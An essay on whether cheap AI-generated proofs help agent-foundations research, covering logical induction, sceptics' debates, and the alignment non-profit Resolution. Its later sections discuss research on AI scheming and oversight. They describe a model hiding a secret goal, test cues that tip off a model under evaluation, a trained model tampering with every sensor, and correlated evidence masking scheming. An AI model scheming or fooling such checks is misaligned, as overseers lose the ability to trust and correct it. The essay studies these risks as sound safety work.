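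This two-line counterexample refutes zero correlation as a definition of "no leak". The engineer should have required zero mutual information, which means that the probabilities of the different signals are the same whatever the leak is. An adversary who knows the leak then learns nothing from it about the signal, however clever he is. The proof covers only the leak she has modelled, so if the power supply also leaks information, she needs another argument. Wentworth concedes that people used secure codes before anyone could prove them secure. But they also used insecure ones, often with disastrous results, and without the theory they had trouble telling them apart.

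Researchers can also use a theorem to find out what a safety argument depends on. A common argument is that a capable AI will act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, because otherwise others could exploit it by offering a series of trades that it would accept but that would together leave it poorer. So-called coherence theorems support this. On episode 15 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth said he had asked what a financial market's utility function was, since nobody can exploit an ideal market this way. He eventually found an existing result that even an ideal market needn't have one.

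A two-person committee illustrates the problem. Ann and Ben jointly hold one asset and swap it for another only if both gain.

| Asset | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

The committee will swap C for A, but it won't swap A for B or B for A. If it had a utility function, A and B would need equal utility, since it refuses the swap in both directions. It prefers A to C, so it would have to prefer B to C too. But it won't swap C for B, because Ann would lose by it, so it has no utility function. Even so, nobody can exploit it, since every swap it accepts leaves both members better off.

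The argument from exploitation therefore needs the further assumption that, given any two options, the AI either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This might well be true of a powerful AI, but somebody has to argue for it, and that was easy to miss before the counterexample.

An impossibility result can save people from working on something that can't succeed. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and others proposed a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One of its attractions was that a reasoner who had checked every instance of a general claim would become certain of the claim. The same year, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer program could even approximate these probabilities. They also proved that no method could have all of a short list of properties that researchers had wanted. When Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out their own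 method in *Logical Induction* (2016), they knew which property to give up.

Lastly, a theorem can establish a standard for practical methods to approximate, as Shannon's program did for chess. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to provide such a standard for reasoning about mathematics. They had in mind the example of Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, whose way of weighting hypotheses AIXI uses. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic recipe is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity, and statisticians now routinely use recipes of this kind. They may well have arrived at them without Solomonoff's help, so this is weaker evidence than the chess case.

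### Logical induction

Probability theory doesn't allow a 10% chance that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although most people would give about that figure and it seems sensible. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Anything implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, and both must be equally certain. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability must be 0. A perfect Bayesian therefore already knows every digit of π and every other mathematical fact that follows from the axioms.

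This matters for AI safety because an AI may have to judge what a program will do when it has no time to run it, and the program may be a copy of the AI. Before 2016 nobody had a good account of which beliefs would be reasonable in that position.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. By day *n*, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. Each trader is a computer program that takes the prices so far as input and computes its trades for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, which is the standard meaning of "efficiently computable".

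A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. On each day, the trader has a net worth under every way of calling statements true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems listed by that day. It exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

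Suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 before then. From that day on, every share is certainly worth $1 and the trader makes another 50 cents a day without end, so these prices fail the criterion.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two statements is true, but don't settle which. If the prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy a share of each for 50 cents in total, and the pair is worth at least $1. The trade doesn't depend on what either statement means. Much of the criterion's strength comes from trades like this, because a trader only has to find one small inconsistency in the prices.

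Garrabrant and colleagues' definition also requires trades to vary continuously with prices. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, some statements would have no stable price. One example is "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and everyone should sell. When trades vary continuously, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

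They proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficiently computable traders, adding more each day. It gives each trader a range of fixed budgets, scales down the trades of those further along the list, and combines all the trades into one big trading firm. Then it finds prices at which the firm can make almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and since the firm can't, no trader can.

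The paper lists seventeen properties people had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed theirs to have just two: a computer can calculate its beliefs, and nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more turned out to follow. For instance, the price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

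The most striking result is that a logical inductor can learn to trust claims long before they can be checked. Take a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. For each input, the claim that the output will be 0, 1 or 2 takes moments to write and perhaps centuries to check. From some point on, a logical inductor gives the *n*th claim a probability close to 1 by day *n*, long before anyone could have run the program. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying the claims cheaply and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If there is no quick way to predict remote digits of π, the inductor's probability that such a digit is a 7 settles at 10%.

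The algorithm is hopeless as a practical tool, as the paper acknowledges. It searches for prices by brute force and has to value the traders' holdings under every consistent assignment of true and false to the statements. For 300 unrelated statements, that means 2<sup>300</sup> assignments, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Even with a faster algorithm, nobody could calculate how long to wait for good beliefs. Suppose someone could calculate a day by which the price of any theorem must have passed 99 cents, another by which it must have passed 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of a statement with no proof settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. Checking the deadlines while searching for a proof would therefore show whether any given statement has a proof, and no algorithm can do this for every statement. The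 theorems guarantee good beliefs "from some point on", but that point could be extremely far away.

Later researchers have used logical induction mainly to develop more theory. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on it to handle claims that may be impossible to settle. A 2024 post in GreaterWrong's index uses logical inductors in work on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance instead of deciding again after each observation. In *What comes with cheap math?*, a researcher describes using logical induction to define when trusting another reasoner makes sense, and then checking which concrete proposals meet the definition.

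The last of these is fairly close to a question that people have about AI. But none of the three is the practical test that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, which was to find approximately stable prices for a limited subject, using a modest collection of fast traders, and see whether the predictions were good. Logical induction has given researchers a definition they can build on, but its value as a standard for working systems is still mostly unproven.

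### What researchers would do with the time

*Logical Induction* has about seven pages of definitions behind its criterion and more than sixty pages of construction and proofs. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, and the definitions may well have been harder to write, but an AI prover could presumably do much of the construction and proofs, leaving people more time for definitions.

Provers could also help researchers improve their definitions. A researcher with a rough idea for a new criterion could use one to check which of the seventeen properties follow from it, which fail, and which contradict each other, then change the criterion and check again. If each round takes days instead of months, she can try some unlikely ideas and will find out sooner if a favourite definition is no good. This seems to me the best argument for welcoming provers into agent foundations, since it makes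 proof a way of testing concepts.

In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, one working theorist reported that models were good at finding known facts and could occasionally finish a proof that was dense but conceptually simple. He and his collaborator found them almost always useless for anything new. Later that year he was still testing newer models, and thought they had improved mainly at what earlier models could already do. The strongest provers have improved a great deal since, but his experience fits the hope that machines will do the routine proofs while people work on the concepts.

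The hope depends on researchers spending the time that way. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the researcher came out ahead only because she stopped after two variants and went back to her motivating question. Yudkowsky's warning sign is also less useful than it was. A paper that was too easy to write used to suggest its author had simplified away the hard part, but a good prover makes almost any paper easy to write.

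*What comes with cheap math?* describes a researcher who seems to have reached the same view from experience. He could have pursued plenty of potential results about trust, but instead he spent a couple of weeks going more slowly, trying to understand the existing ones himself and to judge whether the mathematics was a decent model of reality.

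## The case that agent foundations was already too far from trained systems

Some critics think agent foundations had moved too far from real agents well before anyone could buy an AI-generated proof for a few hundred dollars, and that faster proofs will only produce more work with the same problem.

An anonymous commenter who doesn't work in AI safety made this case under Altair's August 2025 post on LessWrong. The comment was longer than the post, and readers voted it above all the others. The commenter praised Altair for trying to explain his field, but suspected that such explanations are never satisfying because agent foundations doesn't make sense. Altair and several others replied.

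### The mathematics people forget

The anonymous commenter thinks that enthusiasts for agent foundations have heard too many stories about abstract mathematics that later proved useful. Einstein, for example, built general relativity on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had worked out sixty years earlier with no such use in mind. Most elegant mathematics has never applied to anything, but nobody tells stories about it. The commenter guessed that for every model that captures a complicated system, a million similar-looking ones don't, and only observation can tell them apart. The successes also come mostly from physics, which may be a poor guide to the study of minds.

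Another commenter, aysja, replied that scientists forget most experiments too, and nobody concludes that experiments are hopeless. The value of successes matters as well as their frequency. Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines all came largely from thinking, and aysja thinks such ideas account for a very large share of scientific progress.

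The anonymous commenter answered that science is working properly when scientists discard a theory after an experiment. A researcher who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discard a theory. Most of aysja's examples were also thought experiments rather than mathematics, and scientists accepted them only after extensive testing.

One item on aysja's list, Landauer's limit, supports both of them. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Experimenters didn't confirm the limit until 2012, but physicists made plenty of use of the idea before then. Still, Landauer had predicted a specific number that experiments could have contradicted, and theorists of agency seldom make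 predictions like that.

### Computation may be a lucky case

Altair's main precedent for theory without experiments is computability theory. The anonymous commenter, borrowing a point from the AI safety researcher Conor Leahy, suspected that computation is a one-off. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined "computable" in very different ways, then found that their definitions all picked out the same functions, which was good evidence that they had found something real. People have strong intuitions about consciousness too, but nobody has found a comparable definition of it. Comparing agency with computation assumes that different approaches to defining agency will also converge.

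The history of computability suggests a test. If researchers who start from decision theory, control theory and thermodynamics arrive at equivalent definitions of an agent, Altair's comparison will look much better. They don't seem to have done so yet. But proving two definitions equivalent is a task suited to AI provers, so easier proofs could provide some evidence against the sceptics.

Mateusz Bagiński commented that Altair's post had made him take seriously the possibility that armchairs, whiteboards and Lean code might be enough. He thought it just as possible that agency will resemble complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat things but have to observe or simulate most of the behaviour. He mentioned Kleiber's law, by which an animal's energy use rises with the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy.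 Max Kleiber found the pattern in the 1930s by measuring animals. In the 1990s Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it mathematically from the structure of the networks, such as blood vessels, that carry supplies around the body, but they knew what to derive from the earlier measurements.

### People and language models as test cases

Altair had written that he can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist. The anonymous commenter pointed out that people and current AI models do exist and are somewhat agent-like, and that experiments on the models are very cheap. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone would trust it about a later system.

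The commenter quoted a prediction by Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's original agenda, that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of "spaghetti-code" with no cleanly separated goal. Such a mind would be more like a person or a language model than like AIXI. A theorist could answer that the theory applies only to minds that are coherent enough, but it might then exclude the first artificial ones. The commenter wanted researchers in agent foundations to work out which parts of a mind's behaviour fit the description of an agent, and doubted that anyone could do this without new data.

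Altair thought the commenter had read him too literally. When he said he couldn't see the use of experiments, he meant things like training networks, and only for his work at the time. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality, and he wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but he didn't have one yet. He had been working toward one for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

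Nate Showell, another commenter, asked to see such predictions and said the field's persistent failure to produce any had made him doubt its models. Cole Wyeth offered one about how well language models approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor. It had apparently come true, though he called the connection very loose.

In a June 2026 forum post, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, IanWS compared the field to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who built theory on top of theory and wrote it up in algebra-like notation. A commenter replied with an excerpt from a talk they had given at a university in Tokyo, in which they concluded that agent foundations hadn't caught up with deep learning. Theorists had been developing mathematics for agents in general since 2014, and since 2022 they had had machines that could at least simulate agency. Yet the commenter knew of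 hardly any attempt to find out whether ChatGPT does something like logical induction as it processes text, or how Gemini updates its beliefs. In the commenter's view, most existing papers just asked a model what it would do in a puzzle like Newcomb's problem, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. The commenter would have been excited to see the mathematics succeed or to learn why it doesn't help.

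Another commenter defended the distance from current systems, arguing that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, and that experiments on it probably wouldn't be meaningful even then. This commenter thought experiments on current models study only what is easy to observe, and that it would be better to spend decades inventing a way to study what we can't yet observe than to map everything we can.

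A third participant replied that the kind of superintelligence people end up with will probably depend on the path they take to it, so today's models provide information about later ones. The defender partly agreed, but noted that an AI might invent a new kind of AI. That possibility is a problem for experimenters. Theorists avoid it only if they can prove useful things about every possible mind, and the third participant was sceptical of all such attempts.

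### The comparison with string theory

Showell's broader complaint was that agent foundations has the same problems the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder sees in string theory. String theorists study the Planck scale, where energies are about 10<sup>15</sup> times those of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, so no experiment can reach it. Showell thought agent foundations researchers had also put their work beyond the reach of experiments, by reasoning about idealised superintelligences. He said researchers in both fields mainly fit their models to what they can observe and don't predict anything new about it.

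Altair called this a misconception, because he wants to understand agency in general. Showell replied that he had been describing the field's method, not its goal. Altair said this wasn't the usual method either, and named several researchers, including Demski and Wentworth, who mostly don't work that way.

Other commenters on LessWrong weren't sure that the comparison to string theory was an insult. Noosphere89 thought string theory was still the leading candidate in physics because it accounts for everything already observed. Mitchell_Porter explained that the theory has many solutions that contain the known particles. These solutions typically also contain a lot that nobody has seen, and physicists find it hard to calculate whether the masses are correct, although they are getting better at it.

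The comparison makes agent foundations look better than it is in this respect, because string theory has to reproduce a precise body of measurements and agent foundations does not. But string theorists can't build the accelerator they need, whereas anyone can question a language model for a few cents. If Showell is right about agent foundations, its isolation is less excusable than string theory's and much easier to end.

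### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

Whether computability theory is a good precedent depends on whether minds have a simple theory. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this question in September 2018, when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality", according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the resulting debate.

Ngo contrasted two concepts that intelligence might resemble, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write momentum as a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but it can't be calculated from a few basic traits because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, and so finds it natural, for example, that there is one ideal decision theory. Ngo leaned toward thinking intelligence is more like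 fitness, since human minds and neural networks are both messy. He offered this as an intuition and was glad that some realists were working on AI safety.

A commenter, Villiam, answered with a story about early astronomers. One group insists that planets must move in circles, while the other says nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its intellectual descendants find the right answer. Ngo agreed about planets but doubted that the story would end the same way for sociologists studying happiness or investors trying to predict which start-ups will succeed. In those fields, in his view, experimentally minded people make progress while theorists write ever more elegant equations.

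Others objected that biologists do have exact mathematics for fitness. The discussion mentioned the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is an individual's number of offspring, bars mark averages, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait over one generation if offspring inherit the trait exactly. Suppose half the beetles in a population are 10 mm long and leave one offspring each, and the other half are 12 mm long and leave three each. The average of *wz* is (10 + 36)/2 = 23, and the product of the averages is 2 × 11 = 22, so the covariance is 1. Dividing by the average number of offspring, 2, gives a rise of 0.5 mm in average length, from 11 to 11.5.

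The equation is exact, and a prover could derive it easily. But somebody has to count the offspring, and the equation doesn't explain why longer beetles have more of them. A theory of agency might likewise have theorems that are correct but useless until somebody measures their inputs.

Demski, then at MIRI, thought intelligence was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't think the difference mattered much. He argued that biologists wanted a theory of evolution even though fitness is messy, and that people who build minds should want an equivalent theory of intelligence. He also denied that MIRI was studying perfect rationality for its own sake. Logical induction, for example, was an attempt to describe reasoners with limited computing power.

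Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a more specific argument for Ngo's doubt. People build complicated things in layers, and each layer must be reliable enough that people working above it can ignore its details. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about transistors. If each layer were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, ten layers would all be right only 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60% of the time. At 99.99% per layer, they would all be right 99.9% of the time. Shah expected theories of rationality to stay imprecise, and thought that real AI systems would be at least two layers above them.

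Demski accepted that this was the right question and guessed that a precise enough theory does exist. He said a security argument doesn't need an exact model of the attacker, only a few assumptions that are each very likely. Shah replied that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build. They were arguing about bridging assumptions, and Shah's objection is harder to answer than Ngo's, because a researcher could find a beautiful theory of rationality and still not be able to apply it to a neural network.

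Ngo has since written, in a comment under Altair's post, that he now basically endorses something very close to the realism he used to doubt, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He still sees a use for observation. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as scale-free, meaning that they apply to a society as well as to a single mind, and concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

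### What the sceptics' view implies for provers

Most of these arguments are older than today's provers, but they have fairly clear implications for them. Suppose there are 100 coherent definitions of an agent, of which one fits trained systems. A researcher could have a prover derive a thousand theorems from each definition without eliminating any, whereas seven experiments that each ruled out about half of the remaining candidates would leave her with one. This example understates the value of theorems a little, because a prover can also show that a definition contradicts itself or lacks a property its author wanted. But a definition can pass every such check and still not describe any AI that anyone will build.

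On this view, researchers need to engage with experiments, because choosing better theorems won't fix the streetlight effect. Money for automated proof in agent foundations is wasted unless researchers say in advance what a theorem leads them to expect from a real system.

They could do this now for some toy problems. Suppose two copies of a language model each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Let *q* be the probability that the copies make the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3*q* by the evidential calculation and refusing is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*, so the model should cooperate when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. It should always refuse by the causal calculation.

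An experimenter can give the model different values of *q* and see whether its choices change near 71%. If it cooperates at every value, or its answer changes with the wording, neither theory describes it, and more theorems about either theory would be of little use to anyone interested in that model. If its choices do change near 71%, a prover could work out the thresholds for longer games and more players, and each threshold would be a new prediction to check.

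Provers might help with one of the sceptics' complaints even without experiments. IanWS wanted theorists to state their assumptions openly, ideally as axioms, and anyone who writes a theorem in Lean has to do roughly that.

In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 rejects the demand for "empirical grounding" altogether, arguing that if agency has a self-contained theory, as computation does, that theory doesn't need experiments, just as computability theory didn't need physical computers. If agency has no such theory, researchers should be studying something else. The argument may be valid, but it doesn't help a funder who has to decide today whether agency has such a theory. A run of successful or failed predictions would be some of the best evidence available.

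Sceptics have no proof either. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* concedes that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, but adds that nobody has a principled argument that the goal is impossible. The sceptics rely mostly on the field's record, which researchers built up while proofs were slow and laborious. Altair's account suggests that proofs were not what held researchers up, since he says that even more of the discarded work comes before there is any theorem to prove. If so, slow proofs are not a good excuse for the field's lack of predictions.

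## The case for automating theory first, with safeguards

Some researchers agree with the sceptics that theory needs experiments, but are building on AI provers anyway. The main example is Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026. Its founders want to automate as much alignment theory as they can before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

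Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. The founders first called the organisation Sequent, but changed the name two weeks after the launch because, Irving said, a friend had just started a verification company with the same name.

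Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted the organisation $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Agent foundations, one of several fields they plan to work on, has never had much money, and the grant could pay for a lot of automated proof there.

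### Why start with theory

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said he thought superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. He worries that experiments on today's models are a poor guide to superintelligence, because people can still check most of what these models do. Once they can't, a training method that used to work may start rewarding the wrong behaviour. He compared this to training a Go program against one weak opponent, where the program learns tricks that beat that opponent but then loses badly to a strong player.

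Irving sees a few ways to learn about superintelligence in advance. AI companies train the most capable models they can and study those. Researchers can also design a small experiment to reproduce a difficulty they expect later, or write a mathematical model of the later situation. He thinks the companies do hardly any theory because they have come to trust experiments after decades of success with them. A large theory group would therefore add research that the companies mostly don't do.

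He also thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. People can disagree about what an experiment's results mean even when it runs perfectly.

Resolution adds in its founding post that theory can help people decide which automated work to pursue. It says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. For example, if an AI proposes fifty ways of supervising a more capable AI, a proof that forty of them fail even in a simple model would make it unnecessary to test those forty.

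Irving imagines researchers spending their days playing with definitions while AI systems suggest conjectures, prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical checks. This is close to the earlier idea of using provers to test concepts. He hopes the right definitions will need only fairly shallow mathematics, in which case a good theorist might make progress in six months or a year. If they need decades of deep theory, he thinks there won't be time. He is hopeful because few people have looked, which is a reason to try but not much evidence that the mathematics is shallow.

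One of Irving's examples starts from trained systems. A company trains a model on text, uses it to generate new data, trains on that data, and repeats. Irving would like a very simple mathematical model of this loop that reproduces effects people have already seen, such as subliminal learning. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. A theory that can't reproduce this effect would fail a test its author didn't choose, and the sceptics wanted agent foundations to face tests of that kind.

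The argument from checkable proofs doesn't extend to the choice of definitions, which Irving's plan leaves to people, at least at first.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a paper on the theory of supervising AI, describes a similar division of labour. The researchers came up with the ideas and wrote one of the main proofs themselves. They guided an AI to draft the proofs for two other parts, then revised the drafts and checked that they matched the intended arguments.

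### What Resolution concedes

In the founding post, the founders describe their theories and proofs as toy ones and say that another experiment could always add confidence, even after a formal proof. They hope to prove that some training methods would become safe with enough time and data, but they don't expect to prove that any neural network is safe. Their proofs would rely on assumptions about training that may not strictly hold in practice. These are bridging assumptions, so the founders expect to depend on the kind of claim that Rohin Shah doubted anyone could establish.

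They also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that today's models have much worse judgement about this than the best human researchers. Any of their bets could fail, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time even if the AI systems doing the research are honest.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In a public debate with Irving in August 2026 (transcribed by gustaf, 2026), he said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably cannot align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

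### Safeguards against false progress

Resolution's first safeguard is to screen ideas by both proof and experiment. Researchers build a theory to explain some results, derive a prediction from it, and test the prediction. An idea that seems right in theory may fail the experiment, and an impressive experimental result may have no theory to explain why it should hold elsewhere.

As an invented example of how much this could help, suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, 50 of which would help with trained systems. Two filters, proofs and then experiments, each pass 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. The proofs leave 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so 17% of the survivors are good. The experiments then leave 32 good and 38 bad, so 46% are good. But this assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If the experiments rest on the same false assumption as the proofs, they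 might pass all 190 bad ideas, and only 14% of the survivors would be good.

The second safeguard is researchers' taste, meaning their sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Universities often give successful professors larger labs so that their judgement guides more people's work. Resolution similarly wants to put experienced researchers in charge of many AI systems, and to record the researchers' choices so that models can learn from them. A handful of research directors will each have considerable freedom over one area.

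It will also pursue many research areas at once. Irving doesn't claim to know which area will succeed, and thinks success in one or two could justify the whole organisation. He would keep funding the others even if one were doing better, because each extra dollar spent on computing for the same area tends to achieve less.

When researchers from several areas work together, those in one area can set problems for those in another. For example, complexity theorists have shown that a judge who can solve only problems in P, which a computer can solve reasonably fast, could in principle use a long enough debate between AI systems to settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists believe it is much larger than P. The result depends on the honest side having a winning strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability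 via Debate* (2026) points out that such a strategy can exist without any AI being able to learn it, much as perfect play exists in chess although nobody can calculate it. This gives learning theorists the problem of working out when training will find the winning strategy.

Finally, Resolution wants to apply deep ideas to the methods people already use on language models. For instance, agent-foundations researchers have studied how an agent should reason about itself, and Irving thinks this work could help when one model supervises another. Such an idea could be useful long before anyone finishes the theory it came from.

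Irving also wants to celebrate negative results as much as positive ones. Complexity theorists already do this. Some of their most famous theorems show that whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP. An impossibility result may also show that researchers need to reformulate the problem, according to the founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit that hopes to define safety as precisely as cryptographers define security.

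### How correct results can mislead

A month before the launch, Irving and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute, one of whom also helped found Resolution, published the most serious warning about plans like this one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone, their research could still convince people that a dangerous AI is safe.

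They call a task crisp if there is a clear way to tell whether somebody has done it correctly, as with proving a theorem, and fuzzy if there isn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it.

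Alignment involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. For example, researchers can't release a powerful AI to see whether it does harm, so they run safer tests and have to judge how much the results show about how it would behave if released. They then have to combine the evidence to estimate how likely it is that the AI is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A footnote in the paper includes another such task, steering a body of research. This requires deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing, which is the judgement at issue in the worry about provers.

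People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. AI systems also produce far more work than people can review carefully.

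The errors are likely to be correlated as well. Copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so a hundred copies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Papers can also share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how language models acquire a character.

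Suppose that before reading the papers, somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming, and that each paper doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers were independent, the odds would rise to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 20% chance, after reading them, that their shared theory is false, in which case they provide no information at all. The chance of scheming is then

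0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, a hundred times the first estimate. Ten more papers on the same theory would make the first estimate about one in a million, but the second would remain at about 10%.

Each of those papers could contain a correct theorem with a Lean certificate. In agent foundations, the shared theory would be a bridging assumption, such as that a trained system maximises expected value. A prover makes it easy to produce many theorems that depend on this assumption, and a reader who treats each theorem as separate support will become far too confident.

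Scientists usually recover from mistakes like this because later experiments expose them. In the interview, Irving explained why alignment may be different. Suppose companies get capabilities wrong in 20% of new models and alignment wrong in another 20%. When they get capabilities wrong, the model is weak, and they notice and fix it. If they get alignment wrong in a powerful enough model, they may not get another attempt.

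As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work that people can read carefully. Another AI would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the condensed version, and researchers would score that version by how accurate the predictions are. This would help with volume and probably with correlation, but it wouldn't reveal drift, because a condensed version of a thousand irrelevant theorems could score perfectly.

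### What people are able to evaluate

In April 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished three kinds of research by how people can evaluate the work. In the first, they can watch a number improve, such as a model's score at predicting text. In the second, which he calls normal science, they have to interpret results, but experiments and formal methods such as proof help them settle disagreements. In the third, conceptual research, they can only think about a claim and argue over it, as philosophers do, and people have a fairly poor record of judging such work.

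Carlsmith is optimistic about automating much alignment research because he thinks it is empirical and about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. He also says formal methods make research easier to judge, which supports Irving. But he counts formalising the concepts that matter for alignment, and understanding the nature of agency, as conceptual research.

An agent-foundations project therefore often contains both kinds of work. In the earlier off-switch example, anyone can check the theorem. But whether the bonus captures what people mean by a safe agent is a conceptual question, and a longer proof doesn't make it easier to answer.

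Carlsmith would put more emphasis on automating empirical work first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods such as debate to learn when they lead people to correct judgements. This order differs from Irving's, though less than it sounds, because Resolution plans to do theory and experiments together. Carlsmith's order looks safer for agent foundations in one respect, which is that it would improve people's ability to judge definitions before provers produced thousands of theorems from them.

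### Which safeguards protect the choice of question

The earlier theorem about taking the majority reading of several sensors is correct, but it assumes that no AI can fool all of them. Resolution's safeguards vary greatly in how well they would catch this problem.

Proof wouldn't catch a poorly chosen question. An experiment might, depending on who designs it. If a theorem assumes that only a minority of sensors are faulty, and the researcher who proved it builds a simulation on the same assumption, the theorem will pass. But if a colleague gives a trained model access to all the sensors and rewards it for a good reading, the model may tamper with every one, and the assumption will fail. An experiment built to match the theorem only rechecks the answer, so testing the choice of question requires a setting chosen with the motivating question in mind.

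A researcher with good taste might reject the sensor theorem in a minute. Taste is the only safeguard on the list that applies directly to the choice of question, but it is the hardest to verify. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the judgements that people get systematically wrong. Taste will also be scarce if a few directors must judge the output of thousands of AI systems.

Working in many areas helps if they go wrong for different reasons. If six areas each had an independent 30% chance of asking a useful question, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. But all six will use similar provers, and if easy proofs pull every area toward provable variants, the chance could be much closer to 30%. The portfolio therefore protects Resolution better against one director's bad idea than against all the directors being tempted to choose questions that are easy to prove.

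When researchers in one area set a problem for those in another, the people solving it can't quietly replace it with an easier one. If learning theorists proved that training finds the winning strategy, but only for tiny debates, the people who wanted to use debate would object. This protection is useful, but it fails if both groups have stopped paying attention to trained systems.

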